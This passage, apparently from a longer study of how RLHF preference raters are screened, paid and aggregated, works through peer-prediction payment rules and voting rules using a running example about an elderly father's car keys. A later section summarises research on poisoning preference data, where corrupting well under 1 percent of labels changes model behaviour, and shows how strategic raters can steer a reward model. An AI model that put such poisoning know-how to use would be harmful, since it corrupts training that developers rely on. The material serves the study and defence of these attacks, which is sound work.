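In the same year, Anthropic spot-checked raters' writing instead of filtering raters by agreement. Bai and colleagues expected that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. They later found that they agreed with the raters only about 63 percent of the time, which they called poor. A rater with that score would have fallen below OpenAI's cutoff, although the tasks were different. The figure doesn't separate carelessness from differences of opinion, which were likely because raters could decide for themselves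 what "helpful" meant.

Meta required closer agreement. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that candidates took four tests, including one in which they had to match the preferences of Meta's team on at least 27 of 31 questions (87 percent). If those questions were as debatable as the summaries in OpenAI's project, a candidate who agreed with the team as often as OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another would pass about 5 percent of the time. Meta may have chosen clearer questions, which would have made the test fairer but less informative about how candidates would handle unclear ones.

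This kind of screening is still used, even for explicitly moral questions. *D2VBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle value dilemmas in daily life, used raters with at least a master's degree and "no obvious value biases". They had to match experts' labels on 50 samples with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75. Kappa measures agreement, discounting matches expected by chance. On a two-way question with equally common answers, 0.75 means matching 87.5 percent of the time. A thoughtful rater could fail because they weigh loyalty against honesty differently from the experts.

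It is harder to tell what the leading laboratories do now. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, contrasts the detailed account by Bai and colleagues with what Anthropic published about Claude 3 and Claude 4, mainly that outside platforms engage and manage the raters.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Whether rewarding agreement with the payer is a fault depends on what the payer is buying. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply the payer's written standard whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own views.

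They tested the difference by having 60 people mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in three groups of 20 with different instructions:

| Instructions | Average agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% |

Raters who got the short definition disagreed about as much as those who gave their own opinions, and mostly about the same posts. The detailed guidelines raised agreement by 20 points, but there is no reason to think they changed anyone's mind about hate speech. When a payer reports that raters agreed 94 percent of the time, that figure may measure how good the guidelines were.

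Changing the guidelines can reverse a label. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could choose one answer in the first task and the other in the second without changing their opinion of either.

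A payer can have good reasons to want its own standard applied. A social media company has to moderate posts according to a single policy, and the developer in the running example may decide that its assistant should always suggest a driving assessment before anything more drastic. Whether an answer follows the policy is close to a factual question. Golden questions and screening by agreement are then fair, because a rater who works out what the payer wants is doing the job. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let outsiders see the standard and object to it. But guidelines never cover every case, and raters use their own judgement for the rest.

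Descriptive labelling is the right choice for a payer who wants to know what people think, but the payer must decide which people the raters should represent and then find enough of them. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters, and the developer plans to use five per pair. Disagreement is also harder to interpret, since it could be a real difference of opinion or a mistake.

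Payers often don't make clear whether they want raters to apply the guidelines correctly or to share the payer's opinions. An interview guide for researchers in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) defines a "mismatch" as a label the researcher would not want assigned to the data. That covers both a rater who misread the guidelines and a rater who understood them and disagreed, although the guide later asks about errors and subjective cases separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses "approval rate" for the share of labels on which raters and researchers agree. It also found that clearer questions can raise agreement without any pressure on raters. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, raters agreed with one another 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave one overall preference.

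Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons to give weight to raters' judgements. Raters may be standing in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case themselves. They may be supplying evidence about facts or about what the public believes. Or they may have some authority of their own to decide how the model behaves, as a jury does, if the payer picks them to represent the population and agrees to abide by their decisions. Only raters who stand in for the designers should have to match the designers' answers. If the payer wants to learn what the public believes, dismissing raters who disagree with staff biases the evidence towards the staff's views.

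An exception is when the designers want the model to follow public opinion. They can then look for raters who are good at judging what the public thinks. But they should test those raters against a survey of the public, because the designers' own opinions don't show whether the raters are right.

Coyne thinks the more serious problem is a payer who selects raters for agreement and then presents their ratings as the judgement of independent people. When the model does harm, the crowd seems partly responsible, although the payer's opinions decided the outcome. OpenAI avoided this with InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and did not claim that they, their raters or their customers were the right source of values. A developer that uses the same hiring test and then advertises a model trained on "human values" makes a claim its data can't support.

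### Making honesty pay again

The simplest remedy for a payer who does want opinions is to stop paying for matches. With b at zero, the rater in the father's case earns 5 cents for either label, so even a slight preference for telling the truth is enough for an honest answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large project with a similar approach. Raters received instructions headed "Personal Opinion Only" and earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At a minute per comparison, even the lowest rate comes to 47 cents a judgement, about nine times what the developer in the running example planned to pay.

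However, flat pay brings back the problem of raters who click at random. The developer can keep the $2.53 bonus but base it on four questions with undisputed answers, or on repeated comparisons, and promise that answers on matters of opinion won't affect it. Raters have to believe that promise. The developer could show them after each batch which questions had counted, but that would use up golden questions quickly.

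Another option is to let raters explain themselves. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a project to evaluate Russian-speaking language models, candidates took an examination, and if a score differed from the reference answer, a supervisor read the candidate's comments to see how serious the discrepancy was. Suppose the developer does this with the 5-cent bonus, and pays it after a mismatch if a reviewer finds the rater's reason sound. Let q be the chance that someone reviews the mismatch and r the chance that the reviewer accepts an honest reason. The rater who prefers A then compares

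0.2 × b + 0.8 × q × r × b for an honest label

0.8 × b for agreeing with the payer

Honesty pays better only if q × r, the share of mismatches reviewed times the share of honest reasons accepted, is above 0.75. If reviewers accept 90 percent of honest reasons, they have to read more than 83 percent of the mismatches. If a reviewer earns $45 an hour and takes a minute for each, reviewing costs about 50 cents per honest label on a question like this one. The calculation also assumes that a rater who insincerely reports B and guesses wrong can't persuade a reviewer to pay. If reviewers accepted made-up reasons as often as honest ones, honesty wouldn't pay better even if they read every mismatch.

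The developer can avoid depending on mismatches by reviewing randomly chosen judgements and paying an extra bonus for well-reasoned labels, whichever answer they favour. Suppose reviewers read one judgement in ten, and accept 90 percent of honest reasons but only 60 percent of made-up ones. An honest rater then earns an average of 3 cents more per judgement for each dollar of the review bonus. If the developer also keeps the 5-cent bonus for matching, which makes misreporting worth 3 cents more than honesty, the review bonus must be more than $1. If the developer drops the bonus for matching, any review bonus favours honesty. This works only if reviewers can recognise a good argument for an answer they dislike. If they can't, raters will guess the reviewers' opinions instead.

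Even an honest rater may have no settled opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real view on, or formed a view on the spot from the wording. In existing rating data, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The paper recommends checking consistency by rewording questions as well as repeating them. But a rater with a firm idea of what the payer wants will also answer consistently, so these checks can't make up for a bonus that rewards agreement.

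## Paying raters by comparing them with one another

A payer who doesn't want raters to guess the payer's opinion can pay them by comparing their labels with one another. The developer in the running example already buys five labels for each pair of answers, so the comparison costs nothing extra, and nobody has to write an answer key. The simplest rule pays two raters when they give the same label. Since 2004, economists and computer scientists have designed many subtler rules, known as peer prediction. These rules are meant to make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that a rater who expects everyone else to be honest earns the most by being honest too.

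These rules depend on what a rater's own opinion reveals about other people's. Suppose the raters who judge the case of the father and his car keys think that either 90 percent or 50 percent of the crowd prefers answer A, the talk and the driving assessment. They put the odds at 5 to 3 in favor of 90 percent, so before forming their own opinions they expect 75 percent of the others to choose A. A rater who then prefers A treats that preference as evidence that A is popular, and by Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 80 percent. A rater who prefers B, taking away the keys, lowers it to 60 percent but still expects A to win the vote.

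### Output agreement

Under output agreement, the score for a label is

1 if another rater gives the same answer, and 0 otherwise

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 payment rules and traces paying raters by comparison to a 2004 computer game. Two randomly matched players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same word. The game was a cheap way to label pictures, but a player who recognised an Iberian lynx did better to type "lynx", because the other player probably didn't know the species.

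A rater who prefers B has a 40 percent chance of matching another rater by answering honestly and a 60 percent chance by answering A, so reporting A pays better. If everyone who prefers B reasons this way, the developer gets a unanimous vote for A and learns nothing. Raters can also agree to answer A on every task without reading any of them. Each then scores 1 every time, and nobody gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium. Some token platforms add a deposit that raters lose if they end up in the minority, which makes dissent more expensive.

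In practice, some raters with minority views answer honestly because they overestimate how many others agree with them. Lehmann mentions this false-consensus effect as a possible reason why output agreement sometimes works. The effect may wear off once raters see how often their answers fail to match others'.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that paying for agreement is safe when an honest comparison is more likely to match another rater's than to differ from it. They prove that this holds if the items have one underlying order, each rater perceives it with random errors, and nobody has a reason beforehand to expect one item to beat another. Honesty then raises a rater's chance of earning more than any given amount, so it also suits people who dislike risk. The rule works for rankings too. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise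 comparisons, and the payer counts how many of them two raters agree on. The model allows some raters to make more errors than others, but it doesn't cover people who rank the answers differently because they want different things.

### Turning a report into a bet

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, found a way to make honesty pay even for a rater who expects to be outvoted. The payer treats each report as a bet on what another rater will say. If the payer knows the beliefs described above, a report of A becomes a forecast that the other rater has an 80 percent chance of choosing A, and a report of B becomes a forecast of 60 percent. The payer scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they state the probability they believe. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting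 Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, illustrate the method with the Brier score. For a forecast q that the other rater will choose A, the score is

2q − q² − (1 − q)² if the other rater chooses A

2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² if the other rater chooses B

| Rater's report | Score if the other rater reports A | Score if the other rater reports B |
|---|---|---|
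| A (forecast 0.8) | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| B (forecast 0.6) | 0.68 | 0.28 |

The rater who prefers B expects the other rater to choose A 60 percent of the time. This rater earns 0.52 on average by honestly reporting B and 0.44 by reporting A. The rater who prefers A earns 0.68 on average by reporting honestly and 0.60 by misreporting.

But if all raters report A regardless of their opinions, each earns 0.92, compared with an average of 0.64 when everyone is honest. Kong and colleagues show how to choose the scoring rule and adjust the payments so that, when there are two possible answers, raters earn more in the honest equilibrium than in any other. Their method doesn't help if the payer is wrong about what raters believe. With the payments in the table, anyone who thinks the other rater has more than a 70 percent chance of choosing A can expect to earn more by reporting A.

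### Asking raters to predict the vote

The payer doesn't need to know raters' beliefs under the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec (2004) introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. Raters give their own opinion and also predict what share of the crowd will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln (actual share / average predicted share)

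The average here is the geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. In the father's case, raters who prefer A predict that it will get 80 percent of the votes and raters who prefer B predict 60 percent. The scores then depend on how the crowd really divides:

| Actual share for A | Average prediction for A | Score for answering A | Score for answering B |
|---|---|---|---|
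| 90% | 78% | 0.15 | −0.76 |
| 50% | 69% | −0.33 | 0.57 |

A rater who prefers B now thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the crowd is evenly split. Reporting B therefore earns 0.24 on average, while reporting A loses 0.21. This rater expects B to lose the vote but expects the others to underestimate its share. Prelec concludes that the method "removes all bias in favor of consensus."

The second question adds time to a one-minute task, and five raters are too few to measure what share of a crowd gives each answer. Lehmann describes later versions that need only two or three raters, but notes that people can still earn at least as much by colluding as by being honest.

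### Subtracting agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, attack the uninformative equilibria directly. Each rater judges several comparisons, and the payer deducts the amount of agreement that would occur if the answers had nothing to do with the tasks. In the simplest version, the score is

(1 if two raters match on the same comparison) − (1 if their answers to two different comparisons match)

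Now let A be the answer that appears first on the screen, in an order that is random but the same for all raters. If everybody always answers A, they match both on the same comparison and across different ones, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0. Honest raters who match 80 percent of the time on the same comparison and 50 percent across different ones average 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Someone who clicks at random matches half the time in both cases and averages 0.

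A careful judgement takes 57 seconds longer than a random click, which is worth 4.75 cents to a rater who could earn $3 an hour elsewhere. At 16 cents a point, 0.3 points just cover that. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium in their model and that no other equilibrium pays more. If everybody reports the opposite of what they think, they earn the same, though a few questions with undisputed answers would expose that.

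Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, adapt the idea to sellers who don't trust the buyer. They average the deduction over all pairs of different tasks, compute the score with cryptography that hides each seller's labels from the other, and hold the money in a blockchain contract. This could suit raters known only by their crypto wallets.

Their protocol still has the weakness of multi-task rules. The deduction catches raters who ignore the tasks, but not raters who all use the same shortcut. If everyone picks the longer answer, they always match on the same comparison but only half the time across different ones, because the longer answer appears first half the time. They score 0.5, well above the 0.3 for careful reading. Raters who all copied the same chatbot would do just as well.

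Correlated agreement extends the multi-task rule to more than two labels. Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, set out how it works. For labels i and j, the payer calculates

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)

Here P(i, j) is how often two raters give labels i and j on the same task, and P(i) × P(j) is how often the two labels would coincide by chance. The payer counts a pair of labels as a match when Δ is positive, and the rest of the scoring stays the same. Suppose raters can say "much better" or "slightly better" for either answer and use each of the four labels a quarter of the time. If "A much better" and "A slightly better" occur together on 8 percent of tasks, Δ is 0.08 − 0.0625 = 0.0175, so the two labels count as a match. If "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" occur together on only 5 percent, Δ is negative, so they don't count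 as a match.

Both rules assume that the tasks are alike. Mandal and colleagues construct an example with three different tasks in which honest raters average about −0.08, while a rater who always gives the same answer averages about 0.15. Giving each task its own Δ does not prevent this, because the payer deducts matches across other tasks, where raters use the labels with different frequencies. They fix this by replacing P(i) × P(j) in each task's Δ with the average chance that the two labels coincide across those other tasks.

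*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) instead scores each pairwise comparison against others that share an answer with it. Suppose the father's case has a third answer, C, which suggests asking his doctor to talk to him. One rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater reports that A is better than B, they earn 2 points when the second rater prefers C to B and lose 2 points when the third prefers C to A. The reasoning is that if A really is better than B, an unknown third answer will probably beat B and lose to A. Honesty is an equilibrium under the Bradley-Terry model and several others. The researchers also calculated payments for real data on people's tastes in sushi and music, and honest reports did better than false ones even though the data didn't fit the assumptions perfectly.

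### Raters whose values differ from the crowd's

Now take an honest rater who agrees with others on the same comparison only 30 percent of the time. Perhaps the batch is about ageing parents, and the rater comes from a community where adult children usually make the decisions. The match rate across different comparisons is still 50 percent, because the order of the answers is random. The multi-task score is therefore

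0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

If a point is worth 16 cents and each judgement also earns a base payment of 5 cents, the various kinds of rater earn the following:

| Rater | Matches on the same comparison | Matches across comparisons | Average score | Pay per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with common views | 80% | 50% | 0.3 | 9.8 cents |
| Clicking at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 5.0 cents |
| Honest, with unusual views | 30% | 50% | −0.2 | 1.8 cents |
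| Unusual views, reporting the opposite | 70% | 50% | 0.2 | 8.2 cents |

The honest rater with unusual views earns less for a minute of careful reading than someone clicking at random earns in three seconds. The honest rater could more than quadruple that pay by lying every time.

The assumption that raters' opinions about a task are positively correlated, so that one person's honest opinion makes the same opinion from another person more likely, fails here. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, the assumption holds because each task has a correct answer, which careful raters find at least half the time. Two raters who are each right 89 percent of the time match about 80 percent of the time. Someone who matches them only 30 percent of the time appears to be right on 24 percent of the tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge that where no correct answer exists, honest people may be in a minority, which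 makes honesty harder to reward. They also suggest screening raters beforehand for at least 50 percent accuracy, a test this rater would fail.

The payer may not notice the problem. If one rater in ten has a 30 percent match rate and the rest have 80 percent, the average is 75 percent and the pooled data look fine.

Few people disagree with the crowd about everything, and a rater who disagrees only on some comparisons can lie on just those. Suppose a rater matches others 80 percent of the time on 30 comparisons in a batch of 40, and 30 percent of the time on the other ten. The rater would score 7 points by answering honestly and 11 by lying on the ten. A rater who knows which opinions are unpopular, as members of a minority often do, can therefore earn an extra 64 cents a batch by lying.

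The labels then show more agreement than exists. If half of the 20 percent who prefer B in the father's case switch to A, the vote goes from 80–20 to 90–10. The score gap that fits the votes rises from 1.39 to 2.20, and the reward model scores a contested question as if it were nearly settled.

Linking comparisons can still penalize honest raters. If 70 percent of the crowd prefers C to B and 70 percent prefers A to C, a rater who honestly reports that B is better than A loses an average of 0.8 points under the rule from *Carrot and Stick*, but would gain an average of 0.8 by reporting that A is better.

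### Comparing raters with people like them

The payer could compare raters with unusual views only with one another. If they agree among themselves 80 percent of the time, their honest score returns to 0.3. But the payer would have to know which raters belong together, and can't tell that from their wallets. Raters who choose their own group have a reason to join whichever one pays best. The developer would also have to assign tasks deliberately, because with five raters chosen at random for each pair, a rater from a group that makes up a tenth of the crowd has only a 34 percent chance of rating the same pair as another member.

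Past labels could reveal the groups. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) describes a way to do this if a share α of the raters is reliable. Reliable raters roughly agree, so they form a large cluster, and there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. With α at 20 percent, the payer has at most five to examine. The payer rates a few items personally and keeps the cluster that agrees best with those ratings. That makes sense for finding raters who share the payer's standard, but for opinions it makes the payer's views the answer key again. If the payer kept every cluster instead, one person's multiple accounts would look like an unusually united minority, and people who disagree with their own group would still lose money.

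Another reply is to let what counts as a match depend on who is being compared. Mandal and colleagues mention an extension of correlated agreement by Agarwal and others (2017) for crowds with different kinds of people. If two groups usually disagree, the payer can count disagreement between them as a match. The rater with the 30 percent match rate would then score 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for answering honestly. This helps, but only where the disagreement is consistent. The rater who disagrees on ten comparisons out of 40 matches others 67.5 percent of the time overall, so the rule would still pay for agreement on all 40. The payer would need separate estimates for each combination of group and topic. In Mandal and colleagues' analysis, halving the error in such estimates takes about four times as many raters per task.

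Asking raters to predict others' answers helps some of those with minority opinions. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, describe a customer who dislikes a product with an excellent reputation. The customer may still think that most buyers are satisfied, but should now expect more dissatisfied buyers than before. That change in belief makes honesty pay under the Bayesian Truth Serum. *Collective Revelation* states the assumption this requires for matters of taste. Each person's preference for red or white wine has to come, in effect, from a coin toss whose odds everybody knows.

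The rule protects people who are surprised to find themselves in a minority much better than people who have always known they are in one. Someone who has long known that most people reject their view of family duty learns nothing about the crowd from holding it. In the father's case, a rater who prefers B but is already sure that 90 percent prefer A expects a score of −0.76 for answering B honestly and 0.15 for answering A.

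The payer can also pay more for matching on a rare answer. Mandal and colleagues describe a rule that pays matching raters 1 point divided by the answer's usual share. If 75 percent of raters usually choose A and the rest choose B, two raters who both report A earn 1.33 points each, and two who both report B earn 4. A rater who prefers B but expects the usual 75–25 split earns 1 point on average either way, so answering honestly doesn't reduce their expected pay. If the same rater expects a 90–10 split, reporting A earns 1.2 points on average and reporting B earns 0.4.

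### When raters perceive more than they can report

A rater who must choose between "harmful" and "acceptable" usually has a more detailed impression than either label can convey. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study what happens when the payer asks raters to turn such impressions into one of two labels by applying a cut-off. In their main example, impressions are numbers that follow a bell curve centred on zero, and people who look at the same item form similar but not identical impressions.

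If the payer sets the cut-off at 0.1, a rater whose impression is 0.11 should report "high". But this rater thinks another rater's impression has only about a 48 percent chance of being above 0.1, so under output agreement "low" pays better. As raters just above the cut-off switch to "low", the effective cut-off rises and the same reasoning applies to those just above the new one, until everyone reports "low". A cut-off of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any slight deviation from it leads the crowd towards all reporting "low" or all reporting "high". The usual two-signal model would have made output agreement look safe in this case.

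The multi-task rule has the opposite tendency. Suppose the developer wants raters to flag only the most harmful 10 percent of answers. In the same bell-curve model, a rater who sees an answer right at that cut-off expects another rater to flag it 23 percent of the time. Flagging earns 0.23 − 0.10 = 0.13 on average, and not flagging earns 0.77 − 0.90 = −0.13. Raters near the cut-off therefore start to flag more, and the crowd drifts until it flags half of all answers. That result is stable, but the payment rule now determines which answers count as "harmful" instead of the developer's definition.

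Frongillo and colleagues find the same equilibrium for a small-crowd version of the Bayesian Truth Serum. To fix this, they propose collecting three or more labels with correlated agreement and letting the payer merge them into two afterwards, which gives the payer more cut-offs to choose from. This drift in the meaning of a label is a bigger worry for harm ratings than for choices between two answers, which have a natural midpoint when the answers are shown in random order.

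### What happened when people used these rules

Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction on Mechanical Turk in 2014. As Lehmann recounts, participants received one of two private signals, reported one, and saw what each combination of reports would pay. They played many rounds and soon settled on false reports that paid more than honest ones. A control group with fixed pay reported more honestly.

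Some conditions of the experiment put peer prediction at a disadvantage. Participants could learn from repeated play, and honesty took no effort, so those on fixed pay had no reason to slack off. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett add that nobody told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium. Still, raters who judge hundreds of comparisons a week for the same payer can also learn from repetition, and many can talk to one another online.

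Other experiments give some support to comparing people with one another. In one that Lehmann describes, participants had to identify the right box of coloured marbles and could do extra unpaid work to get more evidence. People who bet on one another's answers did more of this work than people on fixed pay, but less than people who bet on the true answer. Variants of the Peer Truth Serum slightly improved peer grading in a university class and the data that online workers gave about themselves. However, people in the marble experiment and the class were judging something outside themselves.

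In most tests of the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers told participants that honesty would maximise their score but didn't explain the scoring, so these studies don't test the formula itself. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who only had to say how much of their earnings they would donate named 77 percent on average, while people who had to donate gave 44 percent. Those who were told that honesty would pay named 47 percent.

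Results on philosophical questions, which are closer to value labels, were mixed. Announcing a reward for honesty significantly changed the answers to four of seven questions in a first study, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect. Most of the rules assume that raters perceive a shared truth, and Lehmann doubts that people do so when they answer such questions. The announcement that honesty will be rewarded may also be false. Under the multi-task rule, the rater with the 30 percent match rate would lose money by believing it, and could find this out by comparing payments with other raters.

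Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too thin and weak to recommend these rules yet for science, policy or business. The main reason is that people can't respond to incentives they don't understand, and most of the rules are very hard to explain. Lehmann also thinks a new rule should have to work better than paying people a fixed fee to answer, which mostly works well.

Even a rule with good incentives on average can pay individuals unfairly. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) examine how well payments track the quality of each person's reports. They point out that an 80 percent chance of an A and a 20 percent chance of an F is not the same as a B. Under the multi-task rule, about 11 percent of careful raters with common views would have a total score of zero or less after ten judgements, while 41 percent of random clickers would be above zero.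 The effect of luck averages out over hundreds of judgements, but not for someone who answers only a few questions on a phone.

Burrell and Schoenebeck tested many rules with simulated students and with real peer-grading data. Most did worse than simple baselines, and the ones that tracked quality best were also the easiest to exploit. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some rules better at tracking quality and harder to exploit. Such a model can estimate how far a student's marks stray from the grade an essay deserves. In the example of the father and his car keys, the model would have to treat the rater who prefers B as someone who makes mistakes.

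## Combining the labels when some raters want to steer the model

The payment rules so far assume that raters care only about money and, at most, prefer not to lie. Some raters also care how the model turns out. Someone whose brother was killed by an elderly driver may want chatbots to tell every family like the one in the running example to take away the father's keys, and may care about that far more than about 5 cents. This rater would use labels to influence how the model behaves, and a false label may do that more effectively than an honest one.

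Whether lying helps a rater depends on the aggregation rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule." A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting.

### Majority vote

When there are only two answers and the developer settles each pair separately, majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the answer you like less can only help it win. A single vote also rarely changes the result. If four other raters judge the father's case and each has an 80 percent chance of choosing answer A (the talk and the driving assessment), the fifth rater decides the result only when the other four split evenly, which happens 15 percent of the time.

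The drawback of majority voting is that a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), three models that labelled posts as hateful or merely offensive gave the majority's label on about 70 percent of the posts that had divided the raters. Raters had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58 percent of the pairs who gave different labels, the two selections overlapped by more than half, which suggests that most of these disagreements came from judging the same words differently, not from carelessness.

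*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reviews research that found that buying more labels doesn't resolve such disagreements. The outcome then depends on who votes. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that using a different mix of raters changed 14 percent of verdicts on whether a text was toxic.

### Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

A payer who suspects that some raters are better than others can give the better raters' votes more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes the classic method, which was developed in medicine to estimate how often each person who records a patient's details makes mistakes, even when nobody knows the true answer. The method starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's. It then estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with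 the provisional answers, uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

In a simple version with two labels, a rater whose estimated accuracy is p gets a vote with the weight

ln (p / (1 − p))

Three honest raters from the last section would receive these weights:

| Rater | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
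| Common views | 89% | 2.1 |
| Unusual views on ten comparisons out of 40 | 72% | 0.9 |
| Unusual views throughout | 24% | −1.2 |

The rater who disagrees about ten comparisons loses more than half of their influence on all 40. The rater with unusual views throughout has a negative weight, so their vote for B makes A about three times as likely. A patient has one true blood type, so if a clerk keeps mixing up two boxes on a form and is wrong three times out of four, it makes sense to count their answers in reverse. The father's case has no true answer, yet the method still counts a steady minority's votes as evidence for the option they voted against.

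Raters who want to steer the model can also exploit the weights. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that this kind of weighting is not strategyproof, because raters can look reliable by siding with the majority. Suppose two raters vote for the expected winner on every comparison except the one in 50 that they care about. If that gives each of them an estimated accuracy of 98 percent, each of their votes has a weight of 3.9. Their combined weight of 7.8 is enough to outvote three honest raters with 2.1 each.

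### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

A developer can also skip the voting and fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if raters are equally likely to see any pair of answers, and there is plenty of data, the reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. This is an old voting rule that, in their version, gives each answer

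the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers

Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by misreporting under the Borda count. Suppose the developer adds answer C, which suggests asking the father's doctor to talk to him, and five raters each compare all three pairs. Three raters rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. Each answer takes part in ten comparisons. The two who want B to win can lie about a single pair by reporting that C is better than A:

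| Answer | Comparisons won, all honest | Comparisons won after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| A: talk and driving assessment | 8 | 6 |
| B: take away the keys | 7 | 7 |
| C: ask the doctor | 0 | 2 |

B now comes first, even though nobody changed their vote between A and B, and A still beats each of the others by three votes to two. With honest labels, the fitted reward model scores A 0.41 above B. After the lie, it scores B 0.31 above A, so it predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer B, although 60 percent said they prefer A.

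The payment rules offer some protection. All five raters think A is better than C, so the payer might well use that comparison as a golden question. Under the contract with the $2.53 bonus, where each comparison has a one in ten chance of being golden, lying about it costs a rater about 20 cents on average. That would deter someone with a mild preference but probably not the rater who lost a brother.

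Even when everybody is honest, the Borda count doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score that information low. Leaving it out is slightly more convenient for the majority but could keep a poor student from going to college. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from raters' comparisons, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly the rater felt.

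"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" suggests training the reward model to give each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range is a sign that raters disagreed or applied different standards. In a test on Anthropic's data, which mixes labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25 percent of prompts written to trick a chatbot. Scoring answers by the bottom of their range cut this to 13 percent in the best case. But this method also gives more power to a determined minority, who can get an answer rejected by always voting against it.

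### How few false labels it takes

Preference data contain many labels that don't fit the rest. Liu and colleagues mention in *How Humans Help LLMs* that such noise exceeds 20 percent in many datasets, and developers still train useful models on them. But a model may not withstand 20 percent deliberately false labels, because these push in one direction instead of largely cancelling out.

*SAFER* (2025), a study of safety in reward models, summarises experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by corrupting well under 1 percent of its preference data. In the running example, that would be fewer than 500 of the 50,000 judgements, which about a dozen people could supply by doing one batch each. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that in a basic class of models, the effect of a reversed label on training follows a simple formula, so an attacker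 can predict the effect.

The researchers in these experiments could choose which data to corrupt. A rater who must label whatever comparisons the developer assigns has much less control, so assigning comparisons at random and limiting each rater's share of the work are easy precautions.

### What one strategic rater can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study whether a better aggregation rule could remove the incentive to lie. In their model, k raters each judge n comparisons that the developer has chosen. An answer has d features, and each rater has private weights for how much they value each one. An answer's value to a rater is

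weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + … + weight d × feature d

Raters choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but they can choose as if they had different weights. They care about how the trained model behaves, not about the labels themselves. The developer wants the model whose answers have the highest average value across all raters.

One of their examples has two raters, two features and two answers, and it fits the father's case well. Let the features be his safety and his independence. Answer A scores 1/2 on both. Answer B scores 3/4 on safety and 0 on independence. One rater cares only about safety and the other only about independence. The safety-minded rater can lie by answering as if independence were a bad thing:

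| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the safety-minded rater | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Value to the independence-minded rater | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Value the safety-minded rater pretends to see | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after the lie | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The developer now trains the model to give answer B. The liar's value rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the true average falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

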